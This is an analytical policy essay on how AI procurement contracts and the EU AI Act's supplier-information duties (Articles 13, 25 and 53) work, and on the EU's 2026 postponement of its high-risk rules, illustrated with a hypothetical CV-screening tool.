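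GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its own purchasing regulation for a whole category of contracts. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, on 6 November. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA plans a formal rulemaking but had set no dates for it when it issued the clause. Until then, the clause is agency policy, which GSA can rescind.

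### The EU's model clauses

European public buyers have a voluntary template for AI contracts. A network of public purchasers supported by the European Commission published the first version in September 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the EU AI Act. Buyers could decide which parts to use for each purchase. The network released an update in March 2025, after the Act had become law. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* lists three documents in the set: a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other systems, and a commentary on how to adapt them.

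The Act calls systems in listed sensitive areas "high-risk". Hiring is one of those areas, so a city buying the CV tool would start from the full version of the clauses. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* says the clauses largely follow the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These cover risk management, the quality of training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for the deployer, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The contract makes each requirement an obligation the vendor owes to the city. If the instructions omitted a known limit, such as the tool's trouble with two-column CVs, the city could demand a correction itself instead of waiting for a regulator.

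The light version is for systems outside the high-risk category that could still harm people's safety or rights. A benefits office might use it for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours and required forms.

The buyer has to attach the clauses to a main contract that settles matters such as price, intellectual property and liability. GSA's clause, by contrast, sets its own cap on one kind of liability and takes precedence over a vendor's conflicting terms of service. A European city could adopt every information duty in the template and then sign a main contract with a liability cap so low that breaching those duties would cost the vendor almost nothing. The template lacks the official standing to prevent this. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) carries a notice that it is a working document, that it does not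 reflect the Commission's official position, and that its users bear full responsibility.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, criticised the 2023 version for relying so heavily on the Act. In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, he called the technique a "conveyor belt" that would carry the Act's shortcomings into public contracts. He also warned, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, that public buyers might choose between the demanding and light versions to suit themselves, much as a draft of the Act then under discussion let providers assess for themselves whether a use was high-risk. He expected most purchases to use the light version.

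His criticism applies most to buyers who copy the template unchanged. A city can use the high-risk clauses for a system that the Act does not classify as high-risk, or add a test that the Act does not require. But doing so requires someone who understands the product well enough to know what to add, and the FactSheet interviews showed that many cities do not have such a person.

### Whether contracts can replace law

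The best argument for contracts is that they can be tailored to a particular use. A statute on hiring tools has to suit thousands of employers, while one employer's contract can require accuracy figures for warehouse jobs in two languages and a warning before any update in the busy season. Contracts can also precede legislation, as the 2023 European clauses did, and a duty written out in full in the contract still applies if a legislature postpones the corresponding law.

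How much of a contract still binds the vendor when a law is postponed depends on the contract's wording. A promise to "provide accuracy results by sex and age every six months" applies whether or not the law is in force, while a promise to "comply with all applicable AI law" adds nothing until the law applies. Terms that refer to an outside document fall in between. The GSA draft, for example, asked for the information an agency needs to complete an impact assessment that a White House memo requires. If the White House withdrew the memo, a contractor could dispute how much of the duty remained. The EU's high-risk template has a similar weakness wherever a buyer defines the vendor's duty by reference to the Act instead of copying out its requirements.

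The main difficulty is bargaining power, since GSA is one of the few buyers that can propose its own terms to an AI company. The law firm Bradley (2026) told contractors in April to expect 60 days to accept the clause or risk losing their place on the Schedule. Even so, GSA revised the text twice and dropped its broadest duties on suppliers. Some of those changes corrected bad drafting, so vendors' bargaining power doesn't explain all of them. But a small employer can't make a threat comparable to removal from the Schedule.

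Small buyers can improve their position by purchasing together. The March draft defined "Government" to include any body that federal law allows to buy through GSA, which for information technology includes state and local governments. A small city buying through GSA's catalogue might therefore get terms that no large vendor would negotiate with it alone. The EU templates give a small buyer good wording but no extra leverage. Law firms also recommend them to private companies, and Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* describes them as practical for any private organisation. But a 20-person firm that sends the template to a major developer will probably get the developer's standard terms back.

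Contracts also bind only the firms that sign them. An applicant rejected by the CV tool usually cannot enforce the vendor's promise to the employer, and another employer using the same tool usually cannot either. No one inspects the vendor on their behalf. If the vendor hides an incident, the employer may never learn that it has a claim. A statute can give a regulator power to investigate and can require the vendor to warn every affected customer, including those that did not ask for a warning. Contracts are a good supplement to a legal duty, and a tolerable substitute for well-resourced buyers while that duty is delayed, but they leave out most of the people who need the information. The AI Act relies partly on contracts, since Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its input suppliers.

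There seems to be no published evidence on whether buyers kept or dropped information clauses when governments delayed AI rules. Most private contracts are confidential, and articles recommending the EU clauses give no figures for how many buyers have used them. The IAPP article describes the clauses as rapidly becoming a source of best practice for private contracts, but that is a practitioner's judgement about their influence, made before the EU postponed its high-risk rules. Public purchasing would be the easiest to study, because many European authorities publish their tender documents. Researchers could check whether tenders for hiring or benefits systems still included the high-risk clauses after the postponement, and whether existing contracts kept them when renewed.

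## What the EU AI Act requires suppliers to tell one another

The EU AI Act makes part of this exchange compulsory. Because hiring is a high-risk use, the vendor of the CV-screening tool must meet the requirements repeated in the EU's model contract clauses. It cannot do so alone, because the developer and the host hold some of the evidence. Four provisions of the Act cover what these firms must provide to one another.

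| Provision | Who informs whom | What they must share | Who is outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The vendor informs the employer | Instructions for use, including accuracy and known risks | Systems that are not high-risk |
| Article 25(4) | Input suppliers inform the vendor | Whatever the vendor needs in order to comply, as agreed in writing | Open-source suppliers, unless they supply a general-purpose model |
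| Article 25(2) | The maker of an ordinary AI system informs a firm that turns it to a high-risk use | Documentation, known failures, access for testing | Makers that have clearly ruled out high-risk use |
| Article 53(1)(b) | The developer of a general-purpose model informs firms that build on it | A description of the model, its capabilities and its limits | Most open-source models |

Article 53 has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Articles 13 and 25 will apply to hiring tools only from 2 December 2027, because the EU postponed its high-risk rules.

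### Instructions for the employer

Under Article 13, the CV tool must come with instructions that state its intended purpose, the accuracy the vendor measured and the metric it used, and any known circumstances that could lower accuracy or endanger people's rights. The instructions must also explain how staff should oversee the tool, what maintenance and updates it needs, and how to collect and read its logs.

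The GovAI FactSheet includes questions about much of this, but many vendors gave no performance results. A vendor that left those results out of its Article 13 instructions would break the law. It would also have to mention the tool's trouble with two-column CVs if it knew about the problem.

An employer is less certain to receive results by sex and age, because the instructions must cover performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". As Schnurr points out, the Act's technical documentation must include accuracy for the groups on which the system will be used, but the vendor writes that documentation for regulators and certification bodies. An employer could reasonably argue that group results are always appropriate for a tool that ranks people, but asking for them in the contract would be safer.

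### The written agreement with suppliers

The vendor needs information from its own suppliers to write accurate instructions. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* requires a high-risk provider and any firm that supplies a system, model, tool, service, component or process for its product to make a written agreement. For the CV tool, these suppliers could include the host, the developer and a company that sold the vendor old CVs for training. The agreement must specify, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art, the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to "fully comply" with the Act. Article 25(4) does not list any documents or set any deadlines.

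Both sides have a duty to make the agreement, so a small vendor may itself be in breach if a large developer will not sign anything beyond its own standard terms.

Breaches of Articles 25(2) and 25(4) used to carry no EU-level fine of their own. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act to allow fines for them of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The new provision on fines covers the "obligations of providers and operators". The Act's definition of an operator includes deployers, importers and distributors, but not companies that only sell data. A regulator might therefore be able to fine the developer for refusing to cooperate, but not the seller of the old CVs.

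The amendments also added "AI model" to the list of inputs, which probably clarifies that the duty already covered general-purpose models. The earlier wording, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 25.4*, did not name models, but it excluded general-purpose models from the open-source exemption, which would make little sense if the duty had never covered them. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, however, described the change in April as extending the duty to developers of general-purpose models.

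The open-source exemption covers suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence. If the vendor uses an open-source program to turn scanned CVs into text, the program's developers have no obligations to the vendor under Article 25(4). The Commission can also limit how Articles 13 and 25 apply to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, where product law already gives equal protection.

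The article's last paragraph protects trade secrets under "Paragraphs 2 and 3" but not under paragraph 4, which contains the written-agreement duty. This looks like a drafting slip, since paragraph 3 doesn't require anyone to share anything. Recital 88, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, does state that suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets. But recitals guide interpretation and are not binding, so a supplier would have a weaker argument for secrecy under paragraph 4 than under paragraph 2.

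### When a buyer changes what a system is for

An employer could use a general office chatbot instead of the CV tool to rank its applicants. Under Article 25(1), this change of purpose makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's maker no longer counts as the system's provider, but Article 25(2) requires it to cooperate with the employer.

Since July 2026, the article has specified that this cooperation includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. This list is more concrete than anything in Article 25(4), although an employer that repurposes a chatbot probably has a more distant relationship with the chatbot's maker than the vendor has with its host.

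The maker can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use might be enough. The employer would then have to prove, without the maker's help, that the chatbot complied. A careful employer would read the terms and choose another product, but an employer whose recruiters have started pasting CVs into the chatbot may not realise that it has become a provider.

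### What developers of general-purpose models must document

Developers have to prepare two sets of documents under the European Commission's *Article 53*. The first describes how they trained and tested the model and gives the results of its evaluation. Regulators can obtain it on request. The second is for firms that intend to build the model into an AI system. It must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and help them meet their own duties under the Act.

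Under Annex XII, the second set must include at least the tasks the model is meant for, the developer's acceptable-use policy, the release date, the architecture and number of parameters, the licence, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and what a firm needs to integrate the model. The developer must also describe the type and origin of its training data and how it selected and cleaned that data. US vendors complained in the FactSheet interviews that they couldn't see what data OpenAI had used, whereas a vendor in the EU is entitled to at least a general description.

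Annex XII does not list test results, so a developer could complete every item in it without mentioning older applicants. The vendor might learn how long a CV the model can process, but would have to rely on the broader requirement about capabilities and limitations to learn how often the model misreads one.

Article 53 helps the vendor because it doesn't depend on a contract. The developer must make the documentation available to any firm that intends to integrate the model, so a vendor that rents the model through a cloud host can still ask the developer for the documentation.

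Most developers can prepare these documents using the Model Documentation Form in the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Developers may use the code to demonstrate compliance until a European standard replaces it. The form combines both sets of information and marks each item as intended for downstream firms, national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Developers that sign up to the code's transparency chapter also promise to answer downstream firms' necessary requests for more information within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional.

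Authorities receive their items only on request. According to the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), a copy of the transparency chapter, the AI Office must give a legal basis and a purpose for each request and may ask only for what is strictly necessary. One purpose the chapter mentions is checking a high-risk system built on another company's model, such as the CV tool. A regulator investigating the vendor could therefore receive information about the model that the vendor has never seen, and would have to keep it confidential.

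Developers of open-source models do not have to prepare either set if they publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs to this category.

This exemption doesn't match the one in Article 25(4). If the vendor downloads a smaller open-source model, the developer doesn't owe it Annex XII documentation, because the published files are supposed to be enough. But the Article 25(4) exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, so the vendor formally still needs a written agreement with the developer, which may not know the vendor exists.

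### Asking every supplier or only the nearest one

In a June 2026 paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, Schnurr compares two ways Article 25(4) could work in practice. In a "bilateral" arrangement, the vendor deals directly with every supplier whose work goes into the CV tool. The vendor would ask the developer for bias tests and the host for logs, and sign an agreement with each. In a "sequential" arrangement, the vendor deals only with the host, which gets what it needs from the developer and passes it on.

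The article's wording favours the bilateral route, since it mentions only agreements between a high-risk provider and its suppliers. Schnurr finds some support for the sequential route in Recital 88, which refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". The vendor incorporates the service it rents from the host, but arguably not what the host's own suppliers contributed.

He prefers the sequential route, mainly because it is feasible. Suppose the vendor replaced its rented model with a ready-made assistant that combines four models and six data sources. To deal with everyone directly, the vendor would need eleven agreements, including some with firms it could not identify. It would need only one if it went through the assistant's maker. The maker would still need terms with its ten suppliers, but it already does business with them and knows when it replaces one.

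The disadvantage is that every link adds delay, as with the chain of 72-hour notices. A host with no expertise in hiring may also fail to recognise which of the developer's test results matter to a CV tool. Schnurr does not estimate the size of either problem.

Whichever route the firms use, Schnurr wants their agreements to combine push and pull. He also proposes three channels, depending on how sensitive the information is. The developer could publish the model's purpose and main functions on its website, with the version they apply to. It could give the vendor performance figures and test procedures privately under a confidentiality agreement. It could give details of internal procedures, data sources or security holes to a regulator or a trusted third party, which would check the information without passing it on.

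The last of these channels has a weak legal basis, as Schnurr acknowledges. Article 25(4) requires suppliers to inform the provider, so telling a regulator instead would not clearly satisfy it. Using a private third party is easier to reconcile with the article, because the vendor and developer can agree by contract that an auditor's assurance is enough. But an assurance is less useful than the facts. If the auditor reports only that the developer handles security weaknesses properly, the vendor still doesn't know that hidden text in a CV can push an applicant up the list, and can't filter it out.

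### What suppliers might share

Schnurr suggests what suppliers could contribute to each of the vendor's main duties. He offers the categories to start discussion, not to state what the law already requires. The examples in the last column are invented.

| The vendor's duty | What a supplier might share | Example for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Intended purpose, risks found, steps taken to reduce them, scope of testing | The developer tested for bias in English but not in Polish |
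| Data governance (Article 10) | Type of data, quality checks, known gaps, results of bias assessments | Few of the old CVs came from people over 55 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Average performance and how it varies, causes of decline, test methods, vulnerabilities, patches | Errors increase when a CV mixes two languages |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | New risks, changes of purpose, updates, a contact for questions | The host will replace the model on 1 June |
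| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Whether the supplier keeps logs, and access to the relevant ones | The host can show which version ranked an applicant |

Schnurr notes that a provider can test the accuracy of its finished system itself, and that suppliers' figures mainly help it find the causes of a weakness. The vendor could discover by testing that the tool ranks older applicants too low, but it might need the data seller to tell it that the training set had few of them.

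Logs are harder to replace, because the host may hold them. The vendor's duty under the Act to keep the logs its system generates covers only those under its control. The vendor could therefore comply fully and still be unable to reconstruct last spring's ranking, unless its agreement with the host covered those logs.

Suppliers also need information from the providers that use their products. Brown argued in 2023 that regulators should require critical information to be shared both up and down the supply chain. Article 25(4) covers only information given to the high-risk provider, so the developer has no equivalent right to be told that its model has been marking down older applicants. Schnurr suggests that agreements should provide for such reports, especially when other products use the same input. Article 73 separately requires the vendor to report serious incidents to the authorities.

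### Where the duty breaks down

Article 25(4) works best when a vendor buys a known component from a company that knows what the component is for. Often the firms are beyond each other's accountability horizon and cannot sign an agreement, because the supplier doesn't know that its input is part of a high-risk system or the vendor doesn't know who the supplier is.

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision and often use other software, make this harder. The European Commission considers that the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models also apply to agents. Suppose the CV tool becomes an agent that looks up each applicant's former employers on a search engine. The search results affect the ranking, so the search company is arguably an input supplier. But the connection lasts only a moment, the agent may choose a different service for the next applicant,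 and the search company does not know its results are being used in a hiring decision.

Schnurr considers a written agreement infeasible in such cases. He leaves open whether web services might be exempt, but says the open-source exemption would not normally cover them, because offering a service for free does not put it under an open-source licence. Until that is settled, a cautious vendor could limit the agent to services it has a contract with, or test how much a false search result changes an applicant's rank.

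Even when both firms know about each other, they may disagree about how much the vendor can ask for. Schnurr derives a minimum and a maximum from the article's purpose. The supplier must at least provide whatever the vendor needs for compliance and cannot reasonably find out on its own. It may refuse requests that are unrelated to a specific duty under the Act or that go beyond the state of the art. The vendor could therefore ask about the age distribution in the training data, because it has a data-governance duty, but the supplier could probably refuse a general request for the developer's source code.

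Between those limits, he suggests that the more an input influences the system's risks, the more information the vendor should be able to request about it. This sensibly lets the vendor ask more about a general-purpose model that reads every CV than about a tool that only converts file formats. It is harder to apply to the old CVs, because the vendor may need to know what is in them before it can show how much they influence the system. Schnurr acknowledges that his benchmark would be hard to apply and wants official guidance on it.

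### The proposal to stop at direct contracts

Schnurr's main proposal is to limit Article 25(4) duties to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider of a high-risk system "concerning that system". Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, but this would not protect a supplier that had a contract for the high-risk system and had knowingly accepted the use, for example by marketing its product for use in hiring.

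His reason is that the Act reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. If every search engine, mapping service and data supplier had to prepare for unknown customers with high-risk systems, rules meant for a few sensitive uses would end up applying to much of the digital economy.

The proposal leaves gaps upstream, however. In the CV example, the developer contracts with the host, and the host with the vendor. Under Schnurr's rule, Article 25(4) would give the vendor a claim against the host but not against the developer, which ran the original tests. Schnurr expects the host to get the information through its own contract with the developer. He accepts that the article is "largely silent" on this part of the chain and asks for guidance on how far upstream its duties should extend.

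Article 53 partly fills the gap, because the developer must give the vendor the Annex XII documentation whether or not they have a contract. It doesn't help with the old CVs if they reached the vendor inside another company's component, since the firm that collected them is not the developer of a general-purpose model. It also doesn't help with smaller open-source models. The open-source exemption in Article 25(4) deliberately excludes general-purpose models, but Schnurr's rule would still exempt most developers of open-source ones, because someone who publishes a model for anyone to download rarely has a contract about a particular hiring tool.

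The words "concerning that system" could narrow the duty further. A vendor that opens a standard cloud account has a direct contract with the host, but that contract may not mention the CV tool. If the host could say that it had sold only general computing services, the vendor might have no claim against anyone. Schnurr would look at the supplier's conduct and the surrounding circumstances to prevent superficial denials. A simpler rule would let the vendor notify the host, and through the host the developer, that it is using the model in a high-risk system. The duty would begin with that notice, so it would not apply to a search engine that nobody had notified.

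CERRE's corporate members, including Apple and Microsoft, which supported the project, discussed drafts with regulators, EU institutions and civil-society groups. CERRE describes its work as academically independent, and the members bear no responsibility for the paper's contents. But companies that supply models and cloud services would have fewer duties under the proposal than under the article's literal wording. There are good practical reasons for a limit, particularly for services that an agent calls briefly, but the reasons for applying the same limit to the developer of the tool's main model are much weaker.

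### Templates, guidance and the first checks on developers

The Act allows the AI Office to recommend model terms for Article 25(4) agreements, which would be voluntary and free to use. According to the European Commission's *Recital 90*, they are meant to make cooperation along the value chain easier. The Office is not required to produce them and has no deadline. In June 2026, Schnurr still described them as something the Office might develop, and recommended that they match each kind of information to one of his three channels.

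Vendors can find private templates in the meantime. The SCL AI Group's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) include a clause on third-party suppliers to providers. By contrast, the European Commission's model clauses for public buyers (2025) leave the vendor to make its own terms with the developer.

The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 25, but the amending law sets no deadline for them. It does set one, 1 August 2027, for guidelines on the overlap with product legislation. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidance on responsibilities along the value chain among the Commission's plans. In summer 2026 the Commission was still settling which systems count as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) reported that firms could comment on the draft guidelines until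 23 July.

Schnurr reports that downstream companies were already asking suppliers to clarify their high-risk duties, and that delays to the technical standards were making this harder. He recommends the Model Documentation Form as a starting point when the supplier provides a general-purpose model. Since the form has to suit every use of a model, a vendor of hiring tools would need to add its own questions about, for example, age and disability.

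There is little evidence of how well developers meet Article 53, partly because enforcement is so recent. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. He says the requests show that the Office now expects developers to have drafted their documentation and either signed the code or found another way to comply.

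Outsiders may not learn much from the replies, because Article 53 requires authorities to keep the documentation they obtain confidential. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, but those questions concern the companies' own security and risk assessments, not what they tell vendors. He also describes an open letter in which three civil-society organisations warn EU leaders that developers' most demanding duties rest on their own declarations, and call on the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

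A vendor has to build its product using the developer's documentation, so it is well placed to notice when that documentation is inadequate. The AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream firms, and the Act gives them a right to complain about a developer. But a vendor whose only product runs on that developer's model may be reluctant to use either.

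## The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to the CV-screening tool from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed most of the duties that the vendor, its suppliers and the employer would have owed one another. The regulation entered into force on 27 July. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and border control, now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028, 12 months later than in the original timetable, which is reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*.

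### Which duties moved

The regulation postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Section 2 contains Article 13, which covers instructions for the employer, and Section 3 contains Article 25, which covers suppliers' obligations to the vendor. The new fines for breaching Article 25 therefore cannot apply to hiring tools before December 2027. Until then, the Act does not require the developer to tell the vendor how it tested its model for age bias.

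Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the postponement did not delay Article 53, which sets out what developers of general-purpose models must document. The vendor can therefore already ask for a description of the model and its limits. But it has no duty yet to explain the finished tool's limits to the employer, whose staff decide what to do with a ranking.

It is less clear whether the postponement affects Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The article belongs to Chapter IX, which the regulation did not postpone. But the regulation did postpone the article that defines "high-risk", so the reporting duty probably won't apply until that definition does.

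The new Article 4a lets a vendor use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity or health, to look for bias where no other data would do. According to the regulation's preamble, this permission applies early so that providers can prepare for the high-risk rules. However, the vendor may not let any other party see the data, so it can tell the developer that the model marks down one ethnic group but cannot send the records behind that finding.

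For machinery, the regulation went further than postponement. It moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Article 25 is not one of them. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028, but the articles it has to draw on also omit Article 25. For example, an industrial saw may have a camera system that stops it when a hand comes too close. Unless the Commission adds a provision similar to Article 25, the saw's maker will have no right under EU AI law to information from the firm that trained the camera's model.

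### An open date or a fixed one

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal of 19 November 2025 that led to the regulation, tied the start of the high-risk rules to a Commission decision that enough support for compliance was available, rather than to a fixed date. This support could include harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that firms can follow to show that they comply, or the Commission's own guidelines. The rules would have applied to stand-alone systems six months after the decision and to product-embedded systems twelve months after it. Without a decision, they would have applied from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

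If the Commission had decided on 1 October 2026 that the support was ready, the vendor would have had to comply from 1 April 2027. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed when the vendor had to comply, because the six months would have ended after the latest possible date.

Parliament and the Council both replaced this mechanism with fixed dates. Both worried that firms would not know when the rules would begin, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* gives "predictability and legal certainty" as the reason. The full Parliament backed its version in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the Council's final approval to 29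 June.

The EU chose the latest start dates in the Commission's proposal. This gives firms certainty, but the rules cannot start earlier, even if every standard is ready by spring 2027. The rules could still start before the standards are ready, because the December 2027 date is fixed. The regulation's preamble calls on the Commission to have the supporting measures in place "in due time", but a preamble is not binding. The Commission's guidance on monitoring a system after sale, for example, is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the hiring rules start.

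### Why a vendor might wait

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* sets out a theory of when firms delay spending that they cannot recover. If a firm will soon learn more about whether the spending is worthwhile, waiting is valuable because the firm can still avoid the cost. Preparing for a law is spending of this kind, since the vendor cannot recover the time it spent negotiating with its host.

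Suppose it would cost the vendor €60,000 to get test results from the developer, sign an agreement with the host and write the instructions. If the vendor waits and the rule arrives on time, it has to do the same work in a hurry for €80,000. If the EU postpones or rewrites the rule, assume for now that the early work is worthless. (Any new work that a rewritten rule demands costs the same either way, so it drops out of the comparison.)

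Let *p* be the probability that the rule takes effect on time in its present form. Preparing now costs €60,000 whatever happens, while waiting costs €80,000 × *p* on average, so preparing is cheaper only if *p* is above 75%. In spring 2026 the legal deadline was still August, but Parliament and the Council had both voted for a delay. A vendor that put *p* at 10% would have expected waiting to cost €8,000. If the same vendor now puts *p* at 90% for the December 2027 deadline, it expects waiting to cost €72,000 and should prepare.

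The invented figures make early work look less worthwhile than it usually is. Accuracy results by age would help the vendor answer a discrimination complaint or a buyer's questionnaire even if the rule never took effect. If half of the €60,000 would still be well spent without the rule, the vendor should prepare whenever *p* is above 60%. A sensible vendor would therefore run the tests first and leave the documents that only the AI Act requires until later. If vendors behave this way, the postponement should reduce paperwork more than it reduces testing.

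A fixed date also doesn't make a vendor start at once. If the work takes nine months, the vendor can wait until the beginning of March 2027 and still finish on time, so it may do little in late 2026 even if it fully intends to comply.

The Commission's open date might have made some firms start sooner. It guaranteed only six months' notice, so a vendor that needed nine months and waited for the decision could have been three months late, and either broken the law or stopped selling the tool. A cautious vendor would have started before the decision. The case for fixed dates is therefore stronger if it rests on helping firms plan than on making them prepare more. PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* describes the committees' case as one about firms planning investment and development.

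The new date is fixed, but *p* is still below 100% for two reasons. The standards are unfinished, so the vendor might prepare the wrong documents. The EU might also postpone the date again, as it did with 2 August 2026.

Each firm's preparation also depends on other firms. A vendor that wants the developer's bias tests in early 2027 needs someone at the developer who is ready to handle the request. If the developer has put that work off until autumn, the vendor gains little by starting early. If the vendor then waits too, the developer has less reason to hurry.

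### A tool launched in March 2027 and one launched in January 2028

The amended Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly from that date on. The cut-off is the date of application of "Chapter III", which is unclear because parts of that chapter start at different times. Abreu Advogados (2026), a Portuguese law firm, read the proposal as moving the cut-off from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, which is the natural reading for hiring tools.

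| Event | CV tool launched in March 2027 | CV tool launched in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The high-risk rules do not apply yet | The vendor must comply in full |
| A private employer buys the unchanged tool in 2029 | Still exempt | Covered |
| The vendor significantly changes the design in 2029 | The exemption ends and the vendor must comply in full | Already covered |
| A city uses the tool | Vendor and city must comply by 2 August 2030 | Covered from launch |

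Before the amendment, the March 2027 tool would have had to comply from its first day. Now a private employer could buy it in 2029 and have no right under the Act to instructions that state its accuracy. The 2030 deadline in the timeline from FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, covers only systems intended for public authorities, so the exemption has no end date for private buyers.

The exemption applies to a type and model of system, so it also covers copies sold later. According to the preamble, a model qualifies if the vendor lawfully placed one unit on the EU market before the cut-off. A vendor planning to launch in January 2028 could therefore sell a single copy in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years. Changes made before 2 December 2027 don't affect the exemption, so the vendor could also finish a major redesign that autumn.

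Neither the Act nor the amendment defines a "significant" change. Under Recital 177 of the original Act, it is equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the rules) and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This definition is hard to apply to an exempt tool, which may never have had that assessment. The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification. Until they arrive, it seems safe to say that a security patch or a new screen layout would not end the exemption, but that adding a component that scores video interviews would. Moving to a different general-purpose model that ranks applicants differently would probably end it too.

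The hardest case is an update that the vendor did not make. If the host replaces the model behind the tool in 2028, the rankings may change even though the vendor has not touched its own software. That could be a significant change in the tool's design, and the vendor would then have to comply in full with the high-risk rules. The vendor needs to hear about upstream updates to know whether the tool is still exempt. But while the tool is exempt, Article 25(4) gives the vendor no practical way to demand that information, because the vendor has no high-risk duties for its suppliers to help with. It would need a contract that requires suppliers to notify it of updates.

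The exemption also gives the vendor a reason to leave faults unfixed. If the tool rejects everyone with a career break, and fixing it means redesigning how it scores work history, the fix could make the tool subject to all the high-risk rules. An employer buying a tool in 2028 should therefore ask when the vendor first sold that version, and use the contract to require any information the law no longer guarantees.

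### Arguments over the delay

The Commission argued for postponement because public bodies were not ready. The standards, the Commission's own guidance and the national authorities meant to supervise firms were all late. It argued that applying the rules anyway would greatly increase the cost of compliance. A vendor that wrote its documentation in spring 2026, for example, might have had to rewrite it when the standard appeared. Arba Kokalari, the centre-right Swedish member who led the file for Parliament's internal market committee, added that companies needed clarity on whether their systems were high-risk. Schnurr's findings about what firms ask their suppliers support this point.

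The evidence on cost is weaker. The Commission estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million for the whole package, which also changed the rules on staff training, registration and smaller companies. It did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and offered no policy options that it could meaningfully compare. Yet Parliament and the Council soon chose a different option, replacing the proposed open date with fixed dates.

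The best-documented opposition came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. In a joint opinion in January 2026, they accepted that some of the reasons for delay might be "at least partially objective", but raised concerns about people's fundamental rights while the technology changes quickly (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They asked legislators to keep the delay short and to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. According to Inside Privacy's *European Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Opinion*, they also pointed out that a later start would leave more high-risk systems outside the rules through Article 111(2).

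That last objection seems the strongest. A 16-month delay can permanently exempt any hiring tool first sold during those months, and the shortage of standards does not explain that exemption. Legislators could have postponed the rules and still required these tools to comply eventually, as they did for public authorities.

The request to split the duties also deserved more attention than it got in the final text. A vendor may reasonably need a standard before it can design a quality-management system, but it needs much less guidance to tell an employer that the tool misreads two-column CVs. The regulation postponed both kinds of duty together. The authorities had more success on registration. The Commission wanted to stop requiring vendors to register systems that are used in a high-risk field but that the vendors themselves have judged not to be high-risk. The authorities objected that this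 would encourage unjustified claims. The final law keeps a simplified form of registration, so an employer can still find out that a vendor has claimed its system is not high-risk.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticised the postponement from the opposite position to the authorities. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real", and concludes that the EU has only gained time. Both views imply that these rules will be disputed again before December 2027.

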